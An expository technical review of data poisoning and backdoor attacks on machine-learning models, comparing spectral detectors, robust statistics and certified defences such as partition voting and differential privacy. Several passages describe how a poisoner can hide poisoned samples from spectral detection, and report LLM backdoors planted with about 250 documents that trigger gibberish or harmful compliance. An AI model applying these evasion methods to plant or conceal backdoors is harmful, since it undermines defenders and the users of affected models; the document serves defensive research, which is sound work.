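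ε log(1/ε) · (L/(L − 2))³, where L = λ + 1/λ.

The cubed factor is about 16 at λ = 3 and 125 at λ = 2, but about 11 million at λ = 1.1. So, unlike the slower method of Ding and colleagues, this method has a useful guarantee only when λ is well above the threshold.

The filter assumes that the true spike is spread over many coordinates, whereas sparse PCA assumes that it is concentrated in a few. The defender can recover a sparse spike after small changes everywhere, or a spread-out spike after one block is rewritten, because in each case the adversary's changes can't take the same form as the spike. But an adversary who can rewrite one block might erase a sparse spike, and small changes everywhere can imitate a spread-out one.

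### When the attacker owns the spike

Theorems about robust recovery don't show that a defender will find poison. In all the problems above, the spike is in the data before the adversary changes anything, and the limits on the adversary ensure that it can't be erased. A data poisoner decides whether to create a spike at all, and chooses its direction, strength and shape. The flat cloud, for example, leaves the covariance unchanged, so even a perfectly robust method for recovering a spike would have nothing to recover.

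The attack that hides a spike by shrinking noise carries over to data poisoning, and the poisoner needs to change only its own samples. Suppose 250 samples are poisoned in the earlier case of 5,000 samples with 50,000 features. In the spiked model, their displacement becomes visible at about 8.2. The average of the noise in the 250 samples has length √(50,000/250) = 14.1. If the displacement is 10, the poisoner can subtract part of this average from every poisoned sample, reducing its length to 10. The displacement and the remaining average noise are nearly perpendicular, so together they have length √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, the same as noise alone. The top eigenvalue then no longer reveals the group, although the subtraction moves each poisoned sample by only 4.1, compared with a typical sample length of 224.

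The trick can hide displacements of up to 14.1. It makes the poisoned samples depend on one another, so it falls outside Huber's model, but an oblivious adversary can use it without seeing any clean data. In the running example, which has 512 features, it hides displacements only up to 1.4, which were already invisible without it.

Adding a rival direction to the data is less useful to a poisoner than to an adversary in sparse PCA. In sparse PCA, the algorithm fails if the rival becomes the top eigenvector. In poison detection, the rival would alert the defender, so it helps the poisoner only if the defender then removes the wrong samples.

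Certifying an upper bound on variance carries over most directly, because the bound is useful whether the spike is the signal or was planted by an adversary. In robust sparse mean estimation, the defender knows that the clean mean has only k nonzero entries, so only outliers that pull the estimate along sparse directions matter. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) uses sparse PCA to certify that no such direction has too much variance after an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the samples. When the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction and each feature has a bounded fourth moment, the resulting estimate's error along sparse directions is of order k^(1/(2L))·√ε. The defender chooses L, and a larger L reduces the error but increases the running time.

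A dataset can contain both a natural spike and an attacker's spike, in which case a large eigenvalue no longer proves contamination. *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) gives an algorithm for finding a natural sparse spike after an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the samples. It scores the samples much as a filter does, but it needs the strength of the natural spike as an input and assumes a version of the stability condition that allows for that spike.

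## Which model describes the spectral detectors used on neural networks?

The backdoor detector of Tran and colleagues looks like an application of the spiked model, because it removes the samples furthest out along the top eigenvector. Tran and colleagues justify it with robust statistics, but their lemma also assumes limits on what the attacker can do. Later detectors combine the two models in other ways.

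### The 2018 detector and its lemma

Tran and colleagues tested the detector on a residual network, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They used several pairs of labels, some chosen by hand and some at random. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, and they added 250 or 500 marked images to the target label. With 500 poisoned images, one round of removal left at most seven in every attack they report. With 250, it usually left ten or fewer, but left 57 in one case. Even then, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 2%, so the remaining images were too few to plant the backdoor.

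The lemma concerns a clean distribution and a poison distribution, neither of which has variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a cut-off along the top eigenvector such that less than a share ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie within it. In the running example, where σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the displacement must be at least √120, or about 11. A Gaussian cloud of poison becomes visible in the top eigenvalue at only 2.6.

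Detecting a spike is easier than separating the samples because the eigenvalue combines evidence from all 250 poisoned samples, while a cut-off must classify each sample individually. If the displacement is 2.6 and the defender knows its exact direction, a cut-off halfway between the two centres would catch about 226 poisoned samples and 460 clean ones. In practice, the defender would not know the direction, because the top eigenvector has almost no overlap with it at the visibility threshold.

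If both groups are Gaussian, the spiked formulas imply that a displacement of about 4.3 meets the lemma's standard of separation. The rest of the gap comes from the lemma's weaker assumptions, which concern only the variance. A distribution with variance 1 can have 5% of its samples as far as 4.5 from the centre, so the two centres must be about 8.9 apart along the eigenvector. The eigenvector may also point somewhat away from Δ, which raises the requirement to 11.

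Even this degree of separation doesn't ensure that the detector removes all the poison. Up to 237 clean samples may lie beyond the cut-off, and they could all score higher than every poisoned sample. Removing the 375 highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples, would then leave 112 poisoned samples.

The detector did much better than that in experiments, although the measured features don't satisfy the lemma's condition. When Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird class, the average feature vector for birds moved by 6.2. Adding marked cars to the cat class moved its average by 7.3. The singular values they report imply that the largest clean standard deviation was about 17 for birds and 14 for cats. With 500 poisoned images, the lemma would require shifts of about 12.5 and 10.6. The detector could still succeed because the condition is sufficient for separation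 but not necessary, but the lemma doesn't explain why it did.

The lemma covers more kinds of poison than the spiked model, since the poison need not be Gaussian. But Huber's model also allows poison with any variance and at any distance from the clean data, which the lemma does not. The flat cloud and the ten weak triggers described earlier are both displaced far too little for the lemma to apply.

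Tran and colleagues' version of the lemma for finite datasets also assumes that all samples are independent draws from a fixed mixture. But they had in mind an attacker who has the training data and knows the network's design and training method. Such an attacker can violate the assumption by reading the data before choosing the poison.

Tran and colleagues also tried methods from robust stochastic optimisation, which are designed to protect a model's accuracy during training, but these couldn't reliably detect the poisoned images. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a method can protect accuracy without finding the backdoor.

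The 2018 algorithm is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examines it on models of source code and warns that poisoning can lead developers to prefer the poisoned model to a clean one.

### SPECTRE

Natural variation in real features can hide the poison. Suppose the clean features have variance 25 along one direction and 1 along all others, and the poison adds a spike of strength 1 in a different direction. The variance in the poison's direction rises to only 2, so the top eigenvector still points along the direction with variance 25. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this made the earlier detector fail in most of the attacks they tried.

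A defender who knew the clean covariance could whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean samples have variance 1 in every direction. The poison's direction, with variance 2, would then stand out. But whitening with the covariance of the mixed data makes the total variance 1 in every direction, including the poison's, which erases the spike. The defender therefore needs to estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data, which robust statistics can do under suitable assumptions.

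SPECTRE has four steps:

1. Project the features of the target class onto their top k singular directions.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust algorithm.
3. Whiten all the samples with these estimates.
4. Score the samples and remove those with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons.

Only the second step has a worst-case guarantee. If the clean data are Gaussian, the covariance estimate has a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), whatever the attacker puts in an ε fraction of the samples. This guarantee requires d²/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Hayase and colleagues used 4,096 features per image, so d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion when ε = 0.05, but they had only 5,000 images per class.

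The projection reduces the dimension, but 5,000 samples would satisfy the formula only for about three dimensions, and Hayase and colleagues used many more. The number of dimensions, k, had to be at most 55 for one attack and at least 85 for another, so they tried a range of values and chose the one that gave the highest average score after whitening. Neither this choice nor the projection, which they computed from the poisoned data, has a guarantee.

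The score combines two simpler ones. Let h be a whitened sample and M the second-moment matrix of all the whitened samples. The score is

hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(M − I)/(‖M‖ − 1))

and ‖M‖ is the largest eigenvalue of M. When α is zero, the score is the sample's squared length divided by k. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top eigenvector. Hayase and colleagues set α = 4, which gives extra weight to directions of high variance without relying on a single one. In an attack with 500 poisoned images, the top eigenvector alone left 118 in the data, while this score left none. In a weaker attack with 62 poisoned images, squared length left 22 and the combined score left five.

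SPECTRE did much better than the 2018 detector in these tests. With 250 truck images marked by one pixel and labelled as deer, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 88% with the 2018 detector and 0.1% with SPECTRE. The 2018 detector did better in Tran and colleagues' tests with the same number of poisoned images, so its performance evidently depends on the trigger and the labels. Hayase and colleagues also tried poisoned images that look correct for their label. Of 125 such images, the 2018 detector found between 0 and 28, depending on how they made the images, and SPECTRE found them all.

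Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. In an attack that used a repeating pattern as its trigger, SPECTRE removed 248 of 250 poisoned images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 105, and omitting whitening removed two. The estimator helps in practice even though the dataset is far too small for its theorem to apply. But an accurate estimate of the clean covariance doesn't guarantee detection. Whitening can't reveal the flat cloud, for example, because that poison leaves no excess variance to amplify. Spectral detectors have also failed against attacks designed to evade them.

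### A proof for a Gaussian attacker

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later analysed a simplified version of SPECTRE. They describe their result as the first theoretical justification for backdoor defences based on robust covariance estimation. It assumes that the clean features are independent draws from one Gaussian and the poisoned features from another. After whitening by the true clean covariance, the poison's variance must be at most some ξ below 1 in every direction, and the displacement must be at least

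constant × √(log(1/ε) + ξ).

With about d²/ε³ samples, filtering then reduces the poison fraction from ε to at most a constant times εʳ, with probability 9/10, for any positive integer r the defender chooses. The constants depend on r. If ε = 0.05 and r = 3, the remaining fraction is at most a constant times 0.0125%.

Wang and colleagues call their assumption Huber contamination, but they require the poison to be Gaussian, so their setting is closer to a spiked model in which the clean and poisoned data may have different covariances. Their proof uses a worst-case theorem to estimate the covariance, then uses the assumed separation to show that the top eigenvector points towards the poison.

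These results differ more in their assumptions than in their algorithms. The table applies the results to the running example, and its sample sizes for the theorems omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Result | Clean features | Poisoned features | Displacement required | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBP visibility | Gaussian, identity covariance | The same Gaussian, shifted | 2.6 | 5,000 |
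| Lemma of Tran and colleagues | Variance at most 1 | Variance at most 1 | 11 | Unlimited |
| Their version for finite data | Variance at most 1, bounded length | Variance at most 1, bounded length | 14 | About 120,000 |
| Covariance estimate used by Hayase and colleagues | Gaussian | Anything | None, but it doesn't guarantee detection | About 105 million |
| Filtering theorem of Wang and colleagues | Gaussian | Gaussian, with less variance | A constant times about 2 | About 2.1 billion |

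Wang and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their raw data. They found that a filter can remove most of the poison in each round and still fail, because the remainder accumulates. When 15% of participants were malicious and the model trained continuously on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with SPECTRE as the only defense.

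Their remedy, shadow learning, reduced this to 1.4%. It trains one model on all the data and a second on filtered data, stopping the second before it learns the backdoor. When the first model predicts the label that the defender suspects the attacker has targeted, the second model decides. With 45% of participants malicious, the attack still succeeded 19% of the time. The total number of poisoned examples a model is trained on can therefore matter even when their share in any one round is small.

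### The features depend on the attack

All these theorems treat the features as given. In practice, a network trained on the poisoned data computes them. If the attacker changes the poison, training produces a different network, and the features of the clean images change too.

Neither model allows poisoning to change the features of the clean samples that remain. In the spiked model, clean features follow the same Gaussian whatever Δ is. An adaptive adversary can delete or overwrite clean samples, but can't move the rest. To apply the worst-case theorems, a defender would need to know that the clean features stay stable for every network the attacker could make training produce, and none of the results above proves that they do.

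Training may strengthen the poison's spectral signature, as Tran and colleagues argued, or weaken it. They concluded that an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from creating this signature. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, points to neural collapse as an opposing effect. Late in training, the last-layer features of all examples with the same label gather around a common point. Poisoned images have the target label, so training draws their features towards those of the clean images in that class.

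Granziol measured this in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Before the trigger was added, the average features of the nine other classes lay 5.1 to 6.2 from the centre of the target class. With the trigger, they lay 1.1 to 1.8 away, while a typical clean image of the target class was 2.2 from that centre. Poison can still be detectable when it lies closer to the centre than a typical clean sample. In the running example, clean samples lie about 22.6 from their centre, yet a shared displacement of 2.6 is enough to affect the top eigenvalue.

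The two effects can coexist, perhaps at different layers. Tran and colleagues got their best average results from the second-to-last residual unit, while Granziol measured the features just before the final layer.

### Large effect, small trace

Granziol also derived a relation between an attack's effect and the trace it leaves in the trained model. The analysis extends the earlier linear work with Flynn to kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and is used to model very wide neural networks. The kernel k(x, x′) is the similarity between inputs x and x′.

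Suppose there are m poisoned examples near a point z, all with the target label y, and let x₀ be a test input that contains the trigger. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The poisoned examples are so close together that their kernel values are almost equal.
- They account for nearly all the change in the model's prediction and its gradient at x₀.

The prediction at x₀ then changes by

Δf = y · k(x₀, z) · m/(nλ + m·k(z, z)),

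where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of regularisation. The poison also changes the curvature of the loss as the input varies. The main term of this curvature has a single direction and size

R · (Δf)², where R = ‖∇k(x₀, z)‖²/k(x₀, z)²

and the gradient is taken with respect to x₀. For fixed R, an attack with a tenth of the effect leaves only a hundredth of the curvature, which can be lost among the curvature that clean data produce.

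R itself can also become very small. For the kernel exp(−‖x−x′‖²/2ℓ²), R equals r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between x₀ and z. When r is much smaller than the length scale ℓ, the effect stays close to its maximum while the main curvature term approaches zero. For example, reducing r from ℓ to ℓ/10 makes the effect 1.6 times as large and the curvature term about 37 times smaller. Granziol finds no such regime for linear kernels, so a linear theory of poisoning would not include it.

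The theorem concerns one term in the curvature of the trained model, so it does not establish Granziol's broader claim that these attacks are provably undetectable by spectral methods. The detectors of Tran and Hayase, for example, use the covariance of the features instead. Granziol leaves open how far the features of real networks depart from the theorem's assumptions.

Granziol compared the top curvature eigenvector with the trigger as the poison fraction increased, using 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both datasets, attacks began to succeed at poison fractions too small for the eigenvector to align noticeably with the trigger. Granziol plots this lag but doesn't give a single number for its size.

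The trigger also didn't always align best with the top eigenvector. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, its largest overlap was with the top eigenvector at 1% and 3% poison (0.50 in both cases), but with the second eigenvector at 2% (0.38). A detector that checks only the top eigenvector could therefore miss a trace of the trigger.

Granziol's defence penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Granziol compared training lengths using 2% poison and randomly cropped and flipped training images. With the shorter training, the strongest penalty in this comparison reduced attack success to 6.6%, with clean accuracy at 75.2%. Training five times as long raised clean accuracy to 79.1%, but it also raised attack success to 70.7%. These figures don't support Granziol's claim that the combination produces networks immune to poisoning.

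### A fixed number of poisoned samples

Most of the theory describes poison as a fraction of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for large language models, the number of poisoned documents can matter far more than the fraction. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more training text for larger models. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. These 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

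Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

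The formula for kernel regression is consistent with this result only if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When m is small, the attack's effect is proportional to m/(nλ), which depends on m alone under that scaling. If λ instead stays fixed as the dataset grows, the effect depends on the poison fraction m/n.

For the spectral detectors, a fixed number of poisons reverses the usual benefit of more data. Replacing ε with m/n in the visibility condition ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > √(d/n) gives, for small ε,

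‖Δ‖² > √(dn)/m.

The required displacement therefore grows like the fourth root of n. If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed at 250, increasing the running example from 5,000 to 500,000 samples raises the required displacement from 2.6 to 8.0, whereas it fell to 0.82 when the poison fraction stayed at 5%.

| Clean and poisoned samples | Poison fraction with 250 poisons | Displacement visible in the top eigenvalue | Displacement required by the 2018 lemma | Worst-case shift of the median |
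|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 2.6 | 11 | 0.066 |
| 500,000 | 0.05% | 8.0 | 110 | 0.0006 |
| 50 million | 0.0005% | 25 | 1,100 | 0.000006 |

The last column shows why robust mean estimation reveals little about this danger. As the amount of clean data grows, 250 poisoned samples barely affect a robust estimate of the average feature vector, but 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments.

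To estimate the scale roughly for language models, suppose every training document has the average length of the poisoned ones, 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a network represents each document by 4,096 numbers. If the clean features are standard Gaussian, 250 poisoned documents become visible at a displacement of about 26 for the smallest model in the study and 56 for the largest. A typical clean feature vector has length 64, only slightly more than the displacement needed for the largest model. These figures aren't predictions for the models that Souly and colleagues trained, because real features aren't Gaussian and the network might learn to move the poisoned documents farther from the clean ones as it trains.

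A defender can make detection easier by narrowing the search. If all 250 poisons lie in a known group of 5,000 documents, the threshold is again that of the smaller dataset. Splitting the data at random makes detection harder, because each part contains fewer poisons. With 100 random parts, the required displacement in each is about 3.2 times as large.

Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker chooses the poison first and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the trained model. This order resembles the oblivious model more than the adaptive one. They argue that to use this advantage, researchers need defences that still work when the number of poisoned samples stays constant as the dataset grows.

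## What can be guaranteed about a trained model whatever the poison?

A defender who can't find the poisoned samples may still be able to limit their effect on the trained model. Several methods give guarantees that hold for any poison within a budget. These methods protect different properties of the model, and which property they protect matters a great deal for backdoor attacks.

### Filtering gradients

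Most models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm computes how each sample's loss changes with the model's parameters, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters against the average. Poisoned samples affect the model through this average, so estimating the average clean gradient is a robust mean estimation problem, with gradients in place of feature vectors.

A defender could run a filter at every step, but each run takes longer than a training step and often removes few samples. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, filter only when training has converged:

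1. Train on the current data until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each sample's gradient at the trained parameters, and run one round of the filter on these gradients.
3. Retrain on what is left, and stop when the filter removes nothing.

The theorem assumes that, at every parameter setting the model is allowed to reach, the clean samples' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average is within σ√ε of the average over the whole clean distribution. Then, with probability at least 9/10, the final parameters are nearly stationary for the clean loss, meaning that no small change to them reduces it at a rate above a constant times σ√ε, plus any error left by the training algorithm. The guarantee holds because training drives the average gradient of the remaining data almost to zero, and the spectral certificate ensures that this average is close to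 the clean one when the filter stops.

The rate √ε is the same as for estimating the mean of a distribution with bounded variance, and it doesn't grow with the number of parameters. But a nearly stationary point need not be a good model. If the loss is convex, Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the excess clean loss by order σr√ε when the parameters lie within a ball of radius r. For logistic regression, under mild conditions on the inputs, their bound is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.05 that is 0.47, ignoring constants, while a model that gives even odds on every input has a logistic loss of only 0.69.

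The method did better in experiments than these bounds suggest. On a spam dataset with 1% poison, the worst attack tested produced an error of 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for other defences and 3% without poison. With 3% poison, six of 48 attacks raised the error considerably more, to as much as 13.5%. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six. These experiments used ridge regression and support vector machines, although the theorem also allows non-convex losses such as those of neural networks. Each round of filtering removed a fixed share of samples, which is simpler than the randomised filter in the theorem.

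### Why a backdoor can survive

The theorem concerns the average loss on clean data, and a successful backdoor barely changes that loss. For example, a linear classifier might have one feature that is 0 in all clean data and 1 when the trigger is present. The clean loss doesn't depend on this feature's weight, so its gradient with respect to that weight is always zero. Weights of 0 and 100 satisfy the theorem equally well, but a weight of 100 may change the predicted label of every example that contains the trigger. A penalty on large weights would restrict the attacker somewhat, but only loosely if the penalty is weak.

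The filter may also miss the poison. Once a model has learned the backdoor, it fits the poisoned samples well, so their gradients are close to zero. In the spam experiments, the model likewise classified some of the poison correctly after the first round, and the filter could detect these samples only after removing other outliers. Removing other outliers might never expose backdoor samples. Filtering before the model has learned the trigger could catch the poison while its gradients are larger, but the theorem for that version still bounds only the clean loss.

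### Voting over partitions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) guarantees individual predictions by splitting the training set into k disjoint parts, training a model on each, and taking a vote of their predictions. A hash function assigns each sample to a part using only that sample's content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting one sample never moves another to a different part. Because training uses fixed random seeds, a part with unchanged contents always produces the same model.

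The certificate follows from counting votes. Suppose the leading label has A votes and the runner-up has B. Inserting or deleting one sample affects one part and hence at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leader to the runner-up, and the gap shrinks by two. The prediction therefore survives any number of insertions and deletions up to

(A − B)/2,

rounded down, or slightly fewer if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up.

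Suppose 180 of 250 models vote for "plane", 60 for "bird" and 10 for other labels. "Plane" leads by 120 votes, so the prediction survives 60 insertions or deletions, or 59 if ties go to "bird". Overwriting a sample deletes it from one part and may insert its replacement into another, so the certificate covers only about 30 overwritten samples.

The defender can compute the certificate from the poisoned dataset. The theorem applies to any two datasets that differ by few enough samples, so if the attacker made at most 60 changes, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction. The guarantee assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, has no failure probability, and holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and the seeds. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of linked data points, where samples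 aren't independent. The argument works as long as each item's assignment to a part doesn't depend on other items the attacker might alter.

### The cost in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a small share of the data, which lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still correctly labelled and certified.

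| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None |

In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, a single network trained on all the images scored 92–93%, and the attack added 250 images. Since no certificate can exceed k/2, a guarantee against that many would need at least 500 parts, with about 100 images in each. Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less on an easier task. For handwritten digits, 1,200 parts gave an accuracy of 95.9%, and the guarantee covered 448 changes for half of the test images.

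*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs n₀ clean samples for accurate predictions, no defence can tolerate more than about n/n₀ poisoned samples in a dataset of n, up to a constant factor. Partition voting would then be close to optimal, since parts of about n₀ samples give n/n₀ votes. The conjecture also implies that more clean data helps against a fixed number of poisoned samples, because the defender can add parts without making them smaller, whereas for spectral detectors more clean data made them harder to detect.

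Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn features from all the images without using their labels, and divide only the labels among the models. With the labels divided into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that one changed label is always enough to flip a model's vote. It calculates how many labels the attacker must change in each part of the training data to move that model's vote, then finds the set of votes that overturns the majority with the fewest label changes in total. The first calculation is manageable for extremely wide networks because they behave like kernel regression,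 so each model's output is a weighted sum of its training labels.

On CIFAR-10, one of their ensembles tolerated a median of 219 changed labels when the training data was split into ten parts, but 173 when it was split into 1,000. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they aren't directly comparable with the 392 above. Another of their models, trained without partitioning, could still certify some test images against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training data. The results suggest that splitting the data very finely can waste robustness that the individual models have. But they don't cover the grey-pixel attack, which adds altered images, and they are exact only in the limit of infinite network width.

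Defenders can also start from a pretrained model and adapt it using a few labelled examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports 96% certified accuracy on one such image task with three poisoned samples, compared with about 60% for partition voting.

### Does the certificate cover the trigger?

The vote certificate applies to any input, including an image that contains a trigger. It guarantees that the ensemble gives that image the same label as it would have given after clean training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore treats backdoors as covered, provided that the trigger doesn't work on a model trained without poison, which is a reasonable assumption when the trigger is one grey pixel.

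However, the defender has to measure the vote gap on the marked image itself, and the CIFAR-10 figures above come from ordinary test images. The number of poisons must also be within the certified budget. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned images over 50 parts, each part receives about five, and all 50 models might learn the trigger and vote for the attacker's label. The certificate would correctly guarantee that this prediction survives about 25 changes, but that doesn't protect against the attacker's 250.

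A stronger guarantee would compare the poisoned model's prediction on the marked image with the clean model's prediction on the original. Rose and Oprea (2026) obtain one in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* by averaging the predictions of models trained on random subsamples, with noise added to the features, the labels and the test input. The attacker may alter a limited number of training examples and move those examples and the test input by limited distances. The noise makes the clean and attacked data statistically similar, and bounding the difference between them limits how far the attack can move the average prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a similar joint guarantee by combining a noisy test input with either partition voting or private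 training. Neither guarantee covers triggers that change the image by more than the permitted distance, as a large, conspicuous object might.

### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose records appear in a dataset. It limits the influence of any one record on the output of a randomised algorithm, and therefore also limits the influence of a poisoned sample. For two datasets X and X′ that differ in one sample, and any set B of possible outcomes, the definition requires

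P(B | X) ≤ e^κ · P(B | X′) + τ.

Smaller values of κ and τ mean stronger privacy. To bound the effect of m poisoned samples, apply the inequality m times, changing one sample at each step. This is called group privacy, and it gives

P(B | poisoned data) ≤ e^(mκ) · P(B | clean data) + τ(e^(mκ) − 1)/(e^κ − 1).

The bound applies directly to backdoors, because the outcome B can be that the trained model labels a particular marked plane as a bird. It requires no assumptions about the clean data or the poison. The attacker may know everything except the random noise used in training.

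The bound weakens exponentially with m. Let κ = 0.1 and τ = 0, and suppose the trigger works with probability 1% after clean training. One poisoned sample can raise this to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 40, the bound is 55%, and with 47 or more it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. To ensure that 250 poisoned samples at most double the probability, κ would have to be about 0.003. The usual private training method limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds noise to the total, so a smaller κ requires more noise and generally lowers accuracy.

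Group privacy is a crude way to analyse a particular algorithm. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* instead tracks the smallest valid τ for every κ. Its certificates for private training are stronger than those of an earlier method, which Rose and Oprea say improved on the group-privacy analysis.

### A backdoor or a natural feature?

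Vote certificates and privacy limit the effect of a small group of samples without determining whether an attacker added them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can reliably tell without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to label it a cat. The same training set could, in principle, have come from people who photograph their cats in hats. A detector would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

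Some triggers work without any poisoning. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary model label the whole picture as a tennis ball. Partition voting doesn't protect against such triggers, because the clean model already responds to them.

The argument rules out a detector that works for every dataset, but a defender who knows something about the clean data can still do better. It also helps explain why partition voting reduces accuracy. Many natural features that improve accuracy appear in only a few training examples, and a method that prevents small groups of examples from affecting the vote suppresses those features along with the backdoors.

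Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(j) be the model's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with some feature, when j other training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at j is g(j + 1) − g(j), the effect of adding one more example. If p examples contain the trigger, the assumption requires its strength at a chosen fraction of p to exceed that of every other feature found in exactly p examples. They argue that an effective backdoor must raise g from a low value to a high one, so g must increase at some j, and that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor.

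To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how each training example affected predictions on the others. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another. If the strength assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough, the best-scoring group of size p is exactly the poisoned set. Finding that group is NP-hard, so they used a local search, which has no such guarantee.

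The strength assumption appeared to hold in seven of the eight attacks tested. In the eighth, with 5% poison, even half of the dataset contained enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor fully, so adding one more had almost no effect. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack was very effective. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but a defender who didn't know which samples were poisoned would have found the problem harder to diagnose.

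With the highest-scoring examples removed, accuracy on marked images was within one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images in all eight attacks. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In one attack with 1.5% poison, accuracy on marked images was 20% without a defence, 31% with the 2018 spectral detector, 20% with SPECTRE and 85% with this method. Another defence, based on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, reached 86% in that attack but 71% in another.

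| Guarantee | What the attacker may know | What is bounded | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filtering | The algorithm and the clean samples, but not the filter's random choices | How fast a small parameter change could reduce the average clean loss: order σ√ε | Bounded variance of clean gradients, and repeated training; backdoors can survive |
| Partition voting | Everything, including the hash function and seeds | The number of insertions or deletions a prediction survives: half the vote gap | Training k models on 1/k of the data each, with lower accuracy |
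| Differential privacy | Everything except the noise drawn in training | The probability of any outcome, including a working backdoor | Noise that lowers accuracy, and a bound that weakens exponentially with the number of poisons |
| Joint training and test noise | Everything except the random draws | The change in a prediction when both the training data and the test input are altered | Many noisy models, and no cover for triggers beyond a set distance |
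| Strongest-feature detection | The clean samples, but the trigger must be the strongest feature | Which samples are poisoned, if the search finds the best group | 100,000 trained networks in the experiments, and an assumption about the attack |

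## Why are results from one model taken to hold in the other?

Most authors state their assumptions. Mistakes usually arise when someone repeats a result without its assumptions, which is easy to do because the two theories share algorithms and vocabulary.

### A threshold for one kind of poison

The visibility threshold depends on how the poison is distributed, but a reader may take it for a property of the method because the spiked formulas and the filter both start from the top eigenvector of the sample covariance. In the running example, with 500,000 samples, the threshold is 0.82 for a Gaussian cloud that scatters exactly as clean data do. An attacker who flattens the cloud along its displacement can move it out to about 1.3 before it shows up in the top eigenvalue, because the missing variance offsets part of the spike. A defender who finds nothing in the eigenvalues can therefore rule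 out a cloud of the assumed shape displaced by more than 0.82, but not other poison at the same distance.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Tran and colleagues describe spectral signatures as "a new property of all known backdoor attacks" that lets them use "tools from robust statistics". Both phrases are fair, and "known" limits the claim to attacks that existed in 2018. A reader may still infer from these phrases that the detector handles arbitrary poison, as robust mean estimation does, but their lemma requires the poison to have bounded variance, an assumption that the theorems about robust mean estimation do not make.

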